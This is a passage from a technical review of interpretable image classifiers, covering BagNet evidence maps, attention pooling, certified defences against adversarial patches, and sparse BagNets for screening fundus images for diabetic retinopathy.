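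On a 496 by 496 pixel scan with 3,364 windows, it would need 161 windows with the same logits. A larger image makes the problem worse if the object stays the same size in pixels. Lower background scores help, and Djoumessi and colleagues push them towards zero with a penalty during training.

The maximum would compare 10 with 0.5 and choose "goldfinch". But it would also choose "goldfinch" if any one of the 576 windows happened to show a piece of the lake that looked like a yellow wing. Top-k with k around 16 would be a compromise for this photograph, but a poor one for a close-up of a bird, where hundreds of windows contain useful evidence. The class evidence map at least lets a user see when dilution has caused an error. Karjauv found signs of the same problem in ordinary pooled networks, which often had the correct class somewhere in the grid when their label for the whole image was wrong.

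### Learned attention weights

Attention pooling is meant to avoid dilution by learning how much each patch should count. A small network computes a score $u_i$ from each patch's feature vector, and a softmax over the patches turns the scores into weights $a_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$. The classifier then applies its linear layer to the weighted mean of the feature vectors. This method is common in pathology, where a microscope slide can contain thousands of patches and only a few may show a tumour.

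Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, measured how much the learned weights improve accuracy on a different kind of image, using 23,271 photographs of bark from 998 trees of 20 species. Côté divided the trees into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four, so no tree appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each rule classified correctly. The "equal weights" column uses the attention model with every weight set to $1/N$.

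| Patch size (pixels) | Patches per photo | Majority vote | Mean of probabilities | Equal weights | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 347 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| 224 | 181 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| 288 | 113 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| 384 | 64 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| 512 | 38 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |

Attention beat majority voting by 0.73 points with the smallest patches and by 0.16 with the largest. A single rule's accuracy varied by two to three points between the five test groups, so these gaps mean little unless they recur across groups. Attention beat equal weights in all five groups at 160 pixels, but the difference at 512 pixels was 0.02 points, and which of the two did better varied by group. Patch size mattered far more than the rule, since going from 160 to 512 pixels added 6.6 points to the attention model's accuracy.

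Côté also measured how evenly the attention model weighted the patches, with 100% meaning that all patches count the same. Evenness rose from 70.7% at 160 pixels to 99.0% at 512, where attention was practically a plain mean. Bark photographs have little background to suppress and almost every patch is informative, so the result doesn't show that attention is useless in pathology. When Côté trained the attention model in a single stage instead of starting from a trained patch classifier, its weights were much less even (50.6%) and it beat equal weights by 1.46 points.

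Because the attention weights sum to 1, the swap from the start of this section still works, and the logit is $S_c = \sum_i a_i z_i^c$. Patch $i$ contributes $a_i z_i^c$ to the logit for class $c$. The weight $a_i$ is always positive and is the same for all classes. A map of attention weights, which readers often mistake for a map of evidence, therefore cannot show which class a patch supports or whether the patch counts against the predicted class.

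In the four-patch example, suppose the attention weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The logits are then 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. All of the evidence for A comes from the patch with the lowest weight, and the other three contribute nothing to A, so the attention map ranks the patches in the reverse order of their evidence for A.

Multiplying the weights by the logits gives the right contributions for this image, but each patch's contribution still depends on the other patches. The weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 come from exponentiated scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3, which sum to 10. Replacing the first patch with one whose exponentiated score is 11 raises the sum to 20 and lowers each of the other weights to 0.15. Those patches then contribute half as much to B, even though their pixels haven't changed.

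In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) tested attention weights on bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported the label and which counted against it. In one task, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They scored each method out of 100 on how well it identified the supporting and opposing digits. The weights of a standard attention model scored 53.1. An additive model, which computes a separate class score for each digit, reached 76.8 with its class scores but only 53.4 with its attention weights.

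The additive scores varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6. They were also somewhat worse than the same model's weights at finding the supporting digits alone (76.4 against 82.1). So the weights helped locate relevant digits, but were little help in telling whether a digit counted for or against a class. Chraki and colleagues' own method, which trains a second set of weights to produce a different prediction, scored 89.7.

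A classifier that sums a separate contribution from each digit cannot solve another of their tasks, in which a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. For bags of two digits, let $r_d$ be the evidence that digit $d$ adds towards "positive". The bags {0, 1} and {2, 3} are positive, so $r_0 + r_1$ and $r_2 + r_3$ must both be above zero. The bags {0, 2} and {1, 3} are negative, so $r_0 + r_2$ and $r_1 + r_3$ must both be below zero. But each pair of sums adds up to the same total, $r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, which cannot be both above and below zero.

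Therefore, no average of separate scores can classify all four bags correctly. The attention weights described above do not help if the final layer is linear, because they only multiply each digit's evidence by a positive number that depends on that digit alone, then divide everything by a common total. In the experiment, the additive model had an AUC of 81.0 on this task, meaning that a random positive bag scored higher than a random negative one in 81.0% of cases. TransMIL, a transformer that lets instances exchange information before pooling, reached 94.6.

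### How far local tampering can reach

How well small windows protect against adversarial patches, such as stickers placed on an object, depends on how many windows the altered area can touch. Suppose the area is a square $p$ pixels wide, the windows are $q$ pixels wide and the stride is $s$. Along one row, a window touches the square if it starts at any of $p + q - 1$ positions, from the one where its last pixel meets the square's first to the one where its first pixel meets the square's last. Windows start only every $s$ pixels, so at most $\lceil (p + q - 1)/s \rceil$ of them touch the square, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same holds along a column, so the number of affected windows is at most

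$$\left\lceil \frac{p + q - 1}{s} \right\rceil^2$$

A square that covers 2% of a 224×224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. The table shows how many windows such a square can overlap and the accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNette with a defence called robust masking. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the correct label, whatever the attacker puts in the square and wherever they place it.

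| Network | Windows in the grid | Windows within reach | Share of grid | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 | 729 | 25 | 3.4% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 676 | 36 | 5.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 576 | 64 | 11.1% | 96.3% | 86.0% |

Larger windows improve accuracy on unaltered images but let an attacker affect more of the grid. BagNet-17 has the highest certified accuracy of the three, by a small margin.

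In ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are larger than the image, a small square can influence most of the grid. Xiang and colleagues attacked the network on 5,000 ImageNet images with squares covering 3% of the pixels. The share of grid positions with a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images.

Small windows alone don't guarantee robustness to attack, because averaging logits doesn't limit how much one window can add. Suppose BagNet-17's mean logit for the correct class is 2 points higher than for a wrong class, which is a total lead of 1,352 points over 676 windows. An attacker who controls 36 windows can cancel that lead by shifting the difference in each one by about 38 points towards the wrong class. Xiang and colleagues found that attacks on ResNet-50 do tend to create extremely large local logits.

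Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence, limits each logit before averaging. It replaces a logit $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. An attacked window can then contribute at most 1 to a wrong class and no less than −1 to the correct class, a difference of 2. If the attacker can reach $k$ windows and the correct class leads by more than $2k$ in the sum over the remaining windows, the attacker cannot change the label. If the attacker can reach 36 windows, the lead must exceed 72.

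Majority voting, which Bosch's classifier uses, leads to the same arithmetic, since each corrupted window can move one vote from the correct class to a rival. Clipping keeps the contributions separate because each clipped score still depends on only one window, but the map must show the clipped scores instead of the originals.

Robust masking, the defence in *PatchGuard*, relies on the corrupted windows being next to each other. For each class, it sets negative logits to zero, finds the block of windows with the highest total, removes that block and adds up the rest. The block is 6 × 6 windows for BagNet-17 when the attacked square covers 2% of the image. The class with the highest remaining sum becomes the label.

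An attacker cannot raise a wrong class's final score above $t$, the evidence for that class outside the attacked block. Let $e$ be the evidence inside the attacked block. The program removes the block with the most evidence, $e'$, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$, and the remaining sum, $t + e - e'$, cannot exceed $t$. For the correct class, the worst case is that the attacker reduces the evidence in one block to zero and the program then removes the remaining block with the most evidence. The proof holds for an image if the evidence left for the correct class still exceeds the bound for every wrong class, at every possible position of the square.

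Removing a block from an unaltered image usually has little effect on accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues removed every possible 6 × 6 block in turn from BagNet-17's grid, average accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. Masking affects the class maps differently from clipping. A class's score is still a sum of patch scores, but masking discards negative evidence and leaves a separate hole in each class's map, whose location depends on all the windows together. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for programs that locate objects in images, uses a BagNet with clipping and notes that masking is also weaker against several separate stickers.

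On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the certified results with BagNets are much lower. The table is for a square covering 2% of the pixels.

| Defence | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Robust masking | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser | vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
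| CertMask | vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

*PatchCleanser* (2021) masks parts of the image itself, classifies the masked copies, and uses a second round of masks to settle disagreements. It works with any classifier, so it doesn't need the small windows that reduce a BagNet's accuracy. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figures as the table for the best version of PatchCleanser. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob and Xiang (2025) extend PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

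Running the network on masked images takes more computation than robust masking, because the number of passes can grow with the square of the number of masks. Robust masking added 4.5 milliseconds to a single BagNet-17 pass of 12.1 milliseconds. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines networks with small and large receptive fields so users can trade off certified accuracy, ordinary accuracy and speed.

The figures in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) need an independent check. The method uses one round of masks, placed so that six of them fully cover any attacked square of the assumed size. If the masked copies disagree and some class appears exactly six times, the method chooses that class. Otherwise it chooses the majority class. The paper proves the sixfold coverage, but the attacker may still influence every copy whose mask leaves part of the square visible. If one of those copies keeps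 the correct label and the rest of them agree on a wrong one, the correct class appears seven times, so the rule about six no longer applies and the majority is wrong. Unless the certification procedure excludes this case, 75.5% is not a guaranteed accuracy.

Neither PatchCleanser nor CertMask produces a class evidence map, because the classifier they run on masked images can combine pixels from anywhere in the visible area.

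## Reading the class maps and what they show on ImageNet

Researchers usually display a class evidence map as colours over the photograph. In BagNet-33's map, a cell with a value of 11.5 adds 11.5/576, or about 0.02, to the image's logit, whatever the other 575 windows contain. A 2019 post on Eric Jang's blog compares BagNets to generalized additive models. These older statistical models compute a separate function of each input and add the results, so a user can inspect one input's effect at a time. The post treats single pixels as the inputs, but in a BagNet each term of the sum is computed from a whole window.

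A cell's value is not a probability. A high value does not mean that the window shows the object, or even that the window supports the map's class more than any other.

### Bright cells that decide nothing

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and one window has a logit of 6 for each. The cell is bright in both class evidence maps, but it raises both image logits equally and has no influence on which is higher. More generally, adding a number $t_i$ to every class's logit in window $i$ raises every image logit by $t_i/N$, and softmax cancels the change:

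$$\frac{e^{S_c + t_i/N}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + t_i/N}} = \frac{e^{t_i/N}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{t_i/N} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

For instance, image logits of 24, 21, 21 and 20 give probabilities of about 89%, 4%, 4% and 2%, and so do logits of 4, 1, 1 and 0.

The table shows the effect on an invented image with four patches.

| Patch | Logit for A | Logit for B | Difference, A − B | Softmax probability of A |
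| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Patch 1 is by far the brightest in the map for A and contributes 1.5 of A's mean logit of 2.0. But it contributes nothing to A's lead over B, because it adds the same amount to B's mean. If its logits for both classes were 0, the means would fall to 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and the lead would still be 0.25.

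The shift $t_i$ can differ from window to window, so two BagNets could give the same probabilities for every image and still have different bright regions in their maps. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) add the same number to every class's weight for one feature, which makes each class's map brighter wherever that feature is active but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting a large enough number turns positive regions negative. Zero therefore doesn't naturally separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, even if the display uses red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

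Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a whole-image network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities did not change, but the Grad-CAM heatmap for a soccer ball moved from the ball to the upper left corner, and the heatmap for "maze" moved there too. Further training would not undo the change, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

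### Maps of the difference between two classes

Subtracting one class's logit from another's removes the shift, since $t_i$ appears in both. The resulting difference map has the value $z_i^A - z_i^B$ in each window, and its average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(z_i^A - z_i^B\right) = S_A - S_B = \ln \frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

The last step holds because $P_A$ and $P_B$ have the same denominator. A difference map therefore splits the log-odds of A against B among the windows, and each window multiplies the odds by $e^{(z_i^A - z_i^B)/N}$. In the table, patch 2 multiplies them by 1.65 and patch 3 by 0.78, while the other two patches do not change them. In BagNet-33, a difference of about 5.7 in one window raises the odds by only 1%.

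With two classes there is only one logit difference to map, but with ImageNet's 1,000 a user has to choose what to subtract. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared several choices using Grad-CAM on 5,000 images and four networks trained on ImageNet. Subtracting the average logit of all the other classes hardly changed the heatmaps, with a mean squared difference from the original below 0.001 after each map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the highest logit among the other classes instead gave differences of 0.03 to 0.09.

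Training probably explains why the average has so little effect. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the image logits, $P_c - y_c$, sum to zero over all classes, because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one $y_c$ is 1. With the stochastic gradient descent that Brendel and Bethge used, the loss gradient therefore doesn't change the average of the 1,000 classes' weights, which stays near its random initial value, close to zero. So a BagNet trained normally should not have a large shift common to all classes, although someone could add one afterwards.

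Subtracting the average logit over all classes does not solve the problem of the patch with logits of 6 for both A and B. If the other 998 classes have logits of zero, the average is only 0.012, so the cell stays bright in both maps. The patch separates A and B from the other classes but does not help to choose between them, and only subtracting B's logit from A's shows this.

Piland and colleagues count the close match with Grad-CAM as an advantage, because they want a replacement that gives the same map on a network that hasn't been tampered with but is harder to manipulate. After they fine-tuned ResNet-50 to put its heatmaps on the image borders, its Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.232 on the same measure, while the maps with the average subtracted changed by 0.057. Subtracting the average gave no such protection on ConvNeXt, another network. The map against the strongest rival is more informative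 for a user who wants to know why one class scored higher than another.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finer-CAM* that on a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the map for the correct class was nearly identical to the map for grandala, another blue bird. The maps were similar because the blue body raised both logits. Mapping the difference between the logits moved the highlight to the wings, whose colour distinguishes the species. By default, they subtract only 0.6 times the rival class's logit to keep some of the object's outline visible. This would leave 40% of any shift common to both logits.

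When one class map is subtracted from another, the subtraction has to come before any clipping, because heatmap programs often set negative values to zero. If a window has logits of −1 for class A and −4 for class B, the difference is 3 in favour of A. After clipping, both values are zero and so is their difference.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. In a BagNet, the raw logits of two classes in the same window can be compared, because any shift affects both equally. But if a program stretches each class's map to its own minimum and maximum, equal colours no longer mean equal logits. *CAPE* (2024) describes ordinary class activation maps, made by applying a class's weights at each position of a network's final grid, as impossible to compare meaningfully across classes.

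Oh and Noh fix the zero point another way, by training a second classification layer that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so shifting a logit changes the answer. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the share of images with both the label and the object's location correct rose from 47.7% to 49.4% for class activation maps but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% for Grad-CAM.

### What softmax does to each patch

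Applying softmax to each window's logits gives a class-probability map. Softmax removes the shift without requiring the user to pick a rival class, and it puts every cell between 0 and 1. Unlike a class evidence map, the resulting map doesn't show how the windows combine into the prediction, although these properties make it look easier to read.

The average of the patch probabilities no longer matches the classifier's probability. In the table, the patch probabilities for A average 0.54, while the classifier's lead of 0.25 gives a probability of 0.56. This gap is small, but a gap of the same kind changed the label in the earlier comparison of aggregation rules.

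Softmax also hides the size of strong evidence. In a two-class problem, a window with a logit lead of 10 has a probability of 0.99995, and one with a lead of 20 is even closer to 1. The two windows look the same on a colour scale, although the second contributes twice as much to the difference between the image logits.

Windows without useful content also cause trouble, because their class probabilities must still add up to 1. A piece of blank wall with a logit of 0 for both classes gets 50% for each, which looks like moderate support. With 1,000 equal logits, each class would get a harmless 0.1%. But if a program colours each window by its most probable class, even the smallest lead gives the wall a label.

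BagNet training compares only the image's probabilities with a label, so it doesn't directly calibrate the patch probabilities. Raising the tench logit by 5 in one patch and lowering it by 5 in another changes both patches' probabilities but leaves the image logit and the loss unchanged. A patch probability of 90% for "tench" is therefore not necessarily a 90% chance that the patch shows a tench, which would require about nine in ten patches with this score to show one.

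Averaging over many windows also pushes patch probabilities towards extremes. For an image to get 95% for "tench" against a single rival class, its tench logit must be 2.94 higher than the rival's. If 58 of the 576 windows supply this whole lead, their own leads must average about 29, and softmax turns a lead of 29 into a probability within one part in a trillion of 1. A window that contains only fingers could therefore get almost 100% for "tench".

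### The windows with the most evidence

Brendel and Bethge ran all three BagNets over the ImageNet validation images to find the windows with the highest logit for a given class. For each class examined, they displayed the top seven windows from images with that label and the top seven from images with other labels. The second group shows what could lead the network to a wrong answer.

| Class | What the top windows show | Where similar windows occur |
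| --- | --- | --- |
| Tench | Fingers in front of a greenish background | |
| Book jacket | Text on the cover | T-shirts, websites |
| Groom | The edge between suit and neck | Many other classes |
| Flamingo | Beaks | Other birds, such as storks |

They also found that the network often took typewriter keys as evidence for handheld computers.

The validation set has 50 images per class, which give BagNet-33 28,800 windows, so the top seven are about one in 4,000. They show what the network responds to most strongly for a class, but most of the evidence for a prediction may come from other windows, because hundreds of moderately high logits can add up to more than a few very high ones.

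The ranking also uses only one class's logit at a time, so a window can rank high for a class even when its logit for another class is equally high. A window of printed text, for example, may score as high for "web site" as for "book jacket". Ranking windows by the difference between the class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes would pick out those that set the class apart, and for some classes the list might look quite different. A feature that occurs in many other classes, for instance, may do little to separate a groom from another man in a suit.

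### Errors traced to patches

Brendel and Bethge looked at four images that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16, a whole-image network, misclassified. For each image, they showed BagNet-33's maps for the correct and predicted classes, along with the three windows that contributed most to each class.

BagNet-33 predicted "Granny Smith", a green apple, for an image that ImageNet labels "cleaver". The image also contains sliced cucumber, and the top windows for "Granny Smith" show the edges of the cucumber pieces, which look like the edge of an apple when seen alone. In an image labelled "miniskirt", prominent lettering led to the prediction "book jacket", a class whose top windows also include text. Parts of a thimble image resemble a gas mask when viewed in isolation, and a green blanket in the fourth image has a texture like guacamole.

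For BagNet-33, this kind of diagnosis uses exact numbers. The model predicts the class whose map has the higher average, and the difference map shows which windows contributed to that class's lead. The three displayed windows cannot explain an error alone. Even if each favoured "Granny Smith" by 30, together they would add only 90/576, or 0.16, to its lead. The rest must come from other windows, such as those along the remaining cucumber edges. For VGG-16, the maps only suggest an explanation, since the model could have made the same mistake for another reason.

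The map shows where the evidence for "apple" is, but not why the cucumber produces it. A person has to infer the reason by looking at the window. Apple-like edges are a plausible explanation, but the colour alone might have been enough, and the window's logit does not distinguish between the two.

### How much the brightness of a cell matters

To test how much BagNet-33 depends on the exact patch logits, Brendel and Bethge altered them in two ways before averaging. In one version, they raised every logit below a threshold to the threshold and left the others unchanged. In the other, they set every logit below the threshold to 0 and every logit above it to 1, so a class's image score became the share of patches with a logit for that class above the threshold.

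At some thresholds, the binarised maps came within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original top-5 accuracy. The paper concludes that the amplitude of the heatmaps is not decisive. This suggests that the number of windows scoring above a moderate threshold for a class carries most of the information needed to place that class in the top five. A reader should therefore not give a small, intensely coloured spot more weight than a larger area of moderate colour.

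Despite this result, brightness still matters in a particular image, because the unaltered BagNet averages the actual logits. A cell of 20 contributes twice as much as a cell of 10. Binarising could also make changes that matter to a user without affecting top-5 accuracy. For example, moving the correct class from first place to fourth would change the predicted label.

The threshold can also change which class wins. In the earlier example of a goldfinch by a lake, a threshold of 1 leaves only the bird's 16 windows, so "goldfinch" wins. With a threshold of 0.3, the weak evidence for "lakeside" counts in full, and "lakeside" wins by 560 windows to 16.

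Binarising reduces accuracy less than majority voting, which lowered BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette by nearly ten points, but the two results are not directly comparable because the networks, classes and accuracy measures differ. The loss may be smaller partly because a window below the threshold for every class adds nothing, whereas in a majority vote even a window showing blank wall counts towards some class.

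Adding the same number to all of a window's logits leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged (the shift ambiguity), but in this test it can push the window over the threshold for hundreds of classes. If trained BagNets had large shifts that varied from window to window, a single threshold for all windows would probably work badly. It works fairly well, which is indirect evidence that such shifts are small in practice, as expected from the argument about the average weights.

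### Do BagNets ignore the background?

Brendel and Bethge showed BagNet maps for the predicted class of ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects, such as a crib or paddles, or on distinctive features like the glowing borders of a carved pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs were important. Brendel and Bethge write that background features, such as the forest behind a deer, are "pretty much ignored".

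Ten images are too few for a general claim about ImageNet. Even if the background played no role in any of them, it could still matter in as many as 26% of images. At that rate, a random sample of ten would contain no such image about 5% of the time.

Weak evidence spread over a large area is easy to miss when judging the maps by eye. Suppose 40 windows on a deer have a logit of 5 each and 400 windows of forest have 0.5 each. The deer stands out and the forest looks almost blank, yet both regions contribute the same amount, 200/576, to the image's logit. A better test would be to add up the logits inside and outside the animal's outline, ideally after subtracting those of a rival class.

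The tench windows show that BagNets use things other than the labelled object, such as the anglers' fingers, which help to predict the label. The forest can still be pale in the deer map, because forest appears behind many kinds of animal and a high deer logit for it would not help to identify deer.

The green background appears in the same tench windows as the fingers, so we cannot tell from these windows how much the green contributes. We could test this by replacing the green with another colour and measuring how far the tench logits fall.

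## Retinal disease and generated images: tasks with small local evidence

Restricting a network to small windows lowers its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by nearly eleven points. The drop should be much smaller where the evidence itself is small, as in early diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The first signs are microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), small bleeds and fatty deposits, which can appear almost anywhere at the back of the eye. Doctors screen for the disease with fundus images (photographs of the retina) and grade it as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative).

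### A penalty on evidence

In 2023, Djoumessi and colleagues trained BagNets with 33-pixel windows on a public collection of fundus images. After they removed poor-quality photographs, 45,923 images remained, which they resized to 512 by 512 pixels. On the layout described earlier, each image has a grid of 60 × 60, or 3,600, windows. The ordinary BagNet classified well, but its maps contained positive and negative values almost everywhere, so a clinician could not easily see what had led to the prediction. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

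$$\text{Loss} = \text{CE}(y, p) + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} \left|A_{ij}^c\right|$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $A_{ij}^c$ is the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of the evidence map for class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call a model trained with this penalty a sparse BagNet, and one trained with $\lambda = 0$ a dense BagNet.

Suppose a lesion adds 20 to one cell of the disease map, while ordinary retinal texture adds 1 to each of 100 cells and −1 to each of another 100. The texture cancels out, so the map sums to 20 with or without it. But the absolute values sum to 220 with the texture and 20 without it, so penalising that sum favours a network that gives the texture a value of zero. The penalty is the same whether the 20 comes from one cell or from twenty cells of 1 each, so it mainly removes evidence that cancels out or contributes little to the prediction.

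The penalty pushes a cell of 0.01 towards zero as hard as a cell of 10, so weak values end up close to zero instead of just shrinking. Cross-entropy can push back on each cell by at most 1/3,600, or about 0.00028. For the two-class task, $\lambda$ was 0.00005. If the program applies the formula as printed, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy on any image whose correct class has a probability above 82%.

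The penalty changes the prediction as well as the map, because the logit is still the average of the map. Hiding the weak cells in a trained BagNet's map would make it tidier, but those cells would still count towards the prediction.

It also discourages bright cells that add equally to both classes and so don't affect the prediction. A window with a logit of 6 for both classes adds 12 to the sum of absolute values, while two logits of 0 would give the same prediction and add nothing.

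### Finding lesions without being shown them

The main task was to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, which call for a referral. The table also gives results for predicting all five grades. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the network detects, and specificity is the share of the others that it clears. Kappa measures agreement with the reference grades beyond chance.

| Network | AUC, referral | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, five grades | Kappa, five grades |
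| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.960 | 81.0% | 99.3% | 86.2% | 0.826 |
| Dense BagNet | 0.957 | 77.9% | 99.1% | 86.4% | 0.830 |
| Sparse BagNet | 0.937 | 75.0% | 100% | 85.0% | 0.780 |

The small windows barely reduce performance here. The dense BagNet's AUC is within 0.003 of ResNet-50's, and it does slightly better than ResNet-50 on the five grades. Adding the penalty reduces performance more, mainly because the model misses more cases of disease.

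The referral figures are not quite consistent. Djoumessi and colleagues put 12% of their images in grades 2 to 4. At that rate, the sparse model's sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 97%, but the reported accuracy is 92.8%. The figures for the three networks imply that 26% to 29% of the test images were diseased, close to the 27% with any retinopathy, so Djoumessi and colleagues may have counted mild cases as diseased. The comparison between the networks is still valid if all three had the same labels.

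To test the maps, an ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test images. Of the windows with positive evidence for disease, 21.9% contained a marked lesion for the dense BagNet and 79.1% for the sparse one. Both networks had learned from only one grade per image, without lesion positions. The exact values are uncertain with only 15 images, but the choice of images is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

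The ophthalmologist then looked again at the sparse model's apparent false positives and decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. This review was not blinded, and because it covered only patches the model had flagged, it could only raise the model's score. A fairer check would have mixed these patches with unflagged ones from the same eyes without telling her which were which.

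Even in diseased eyes, most of the sparse map's non-zero cells supported "healthy". Only 37.4% supported disease, up from 14.5% in the dense map. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that this is because most of a diseased retina has no lesions. A healthy eye contains only normal tissue, so an averaging classifier has to count normal tissue as evidence for "healthy". The few lesion windows in a diseased eye must then outweigh the evidence from the normal tissue around them. This is the same dilution problem as in the example of the goldfinch by the lake.

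### Why the sparse model missed severe disease

On the five-grade task, the sparse BagNet recognised none of the severe cases. It graded 95% of them as moderate, along with 70% of the proliferative cases. Missing the severe cases barely lowers overall accuracy, because they make up only 3% of the images. The patients would still get a referral, but the grade would make their cases look less urgent than they are.

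Djoumessi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model was not designed to detect the larger lesions of late disease. But the dense BagNet has the same 33-pixel windows and graded 52% of severe cases correctly, so window size cannot be the whole explanation, and something about the penalty must have caused the difference.

In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) offer another explanation. They observed that stronger penalties often led to failures on late stages, which they attribute to the rarity of those stages in the training data. This fits the loss better. A window that counts as evidence for "severe" adds to the penalty in every image where something similar appears, including moderate cases, which are more than twice as common. But it lowers the cross-entropy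 mainly on the few severe cases. Giving severe cases more weight in the cross-entropy, with the penalty and windows unchanged, would test this explanation directly.

### Prototypes and attention

A sparse map shows where the evidence is, but a clinician still has to work out what the network detected there. Proto-BagNet, which Djoumessi and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds example patches for comparison. It learns five prototypes per class. Each prototype is a feature vector, which training replaces with the nearest feature vector from a real training image. Since a BagNet feature vector depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, each prototype corresponds to a patch of that size in a training image, which the program can display.

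To classify a scan, the network measures how similar each window is to each prototype and averages the five highest similarities for each prototype. It then adds up these averages within each class. The older ProtoPNet applies the same idea with a ResNet-50, whose receptive field covers most of the scan. The crop it displays as a "prototype" does not match that field, so the feature vector was determined by a different region from the one shown.

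The task was to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. All five disease prototypes came from areas with drusen, and an ophthalmologist could describe what each one showed, for example "soft drusen". In 40 scans with marked drusen, 84% of the windows most similar to the disease prototypes contained drusen.

Proto-BagNet was less accurate than the word "comparably" in the paper's abstract suggests. On 498 test scans, its accuracy was 96.8%, against 98.8% for a dense BagNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. It missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ResNet-50 missed about 2.

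The 2025 hybrid instead gives the windows some context. It passes BagNet-33's grid of features through self-attention, which lets positions exchange information, and a linear layer then produces the evidence maps. The maps still average exactly to the logits, but each cell now depends on more than one 33-pixel window. The attention works on blocks of 10 by 10 positions, and each block covers at least 105 by 105 pixels of the image.

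The table compares networks on the five retinopathy grades and on six stages of age-related macular degeneration, a disease with larger lesions.

| Network | Retinopathy: accuracy | Retinopathy: kappa | Macular degeneration: accuracy | Macular degeneration: kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 0.815 | 78.2% | 0.899 |
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 0.826 | 74.5% | 0.882 |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 86.0% | 0.838 | 76.8% | 0.895 |
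| The same, with penalty | 85.3% | 0.809 | 77.3% | 0.905 |

For retinopathy, context added 0.1 points of accuracy, although the network grew from 16 to 63 million parameters. For macular degeneration, BagNet-33 was 3.7 points behind ResNet-50, and adding attention closed more than half of the gap. Classifiers with small windows lose little accuracy when the lesions fit inside the windows, and lose more as lesions grow. Djoumessi and colleagues also report that the hybrid with the penalty located lesions more precisely than BagNet-33 on 81 annotated images from another collection, and that it reduced the failure on late stages.

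### Do the maps help ophthalmologists?

A map can mark lesions correctly without helping a doctor who would have seen them anyway. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such maps help doctors, using a sparse BagNet trained to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases. Its AUC was 0.904, compared with 0.935 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had the higher AUC on six of ten external datasets, and the sparse BagNet on the other four.

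They first repeated the lesion test on a larger scale. Three ophthalmologists marked 65 images, and a lesion counted if any of them had marked it. About 95% of the windows that the sparse BagNet highlighted contained a lesion (the paper gives both 94.1% and 96.0%), compared with 65.6% for guided backpropagation, a post-hoc method applied to ResNet-50. The sparse BagNet's precision was lower, at 78%, on mild cases, where doctors most need help.

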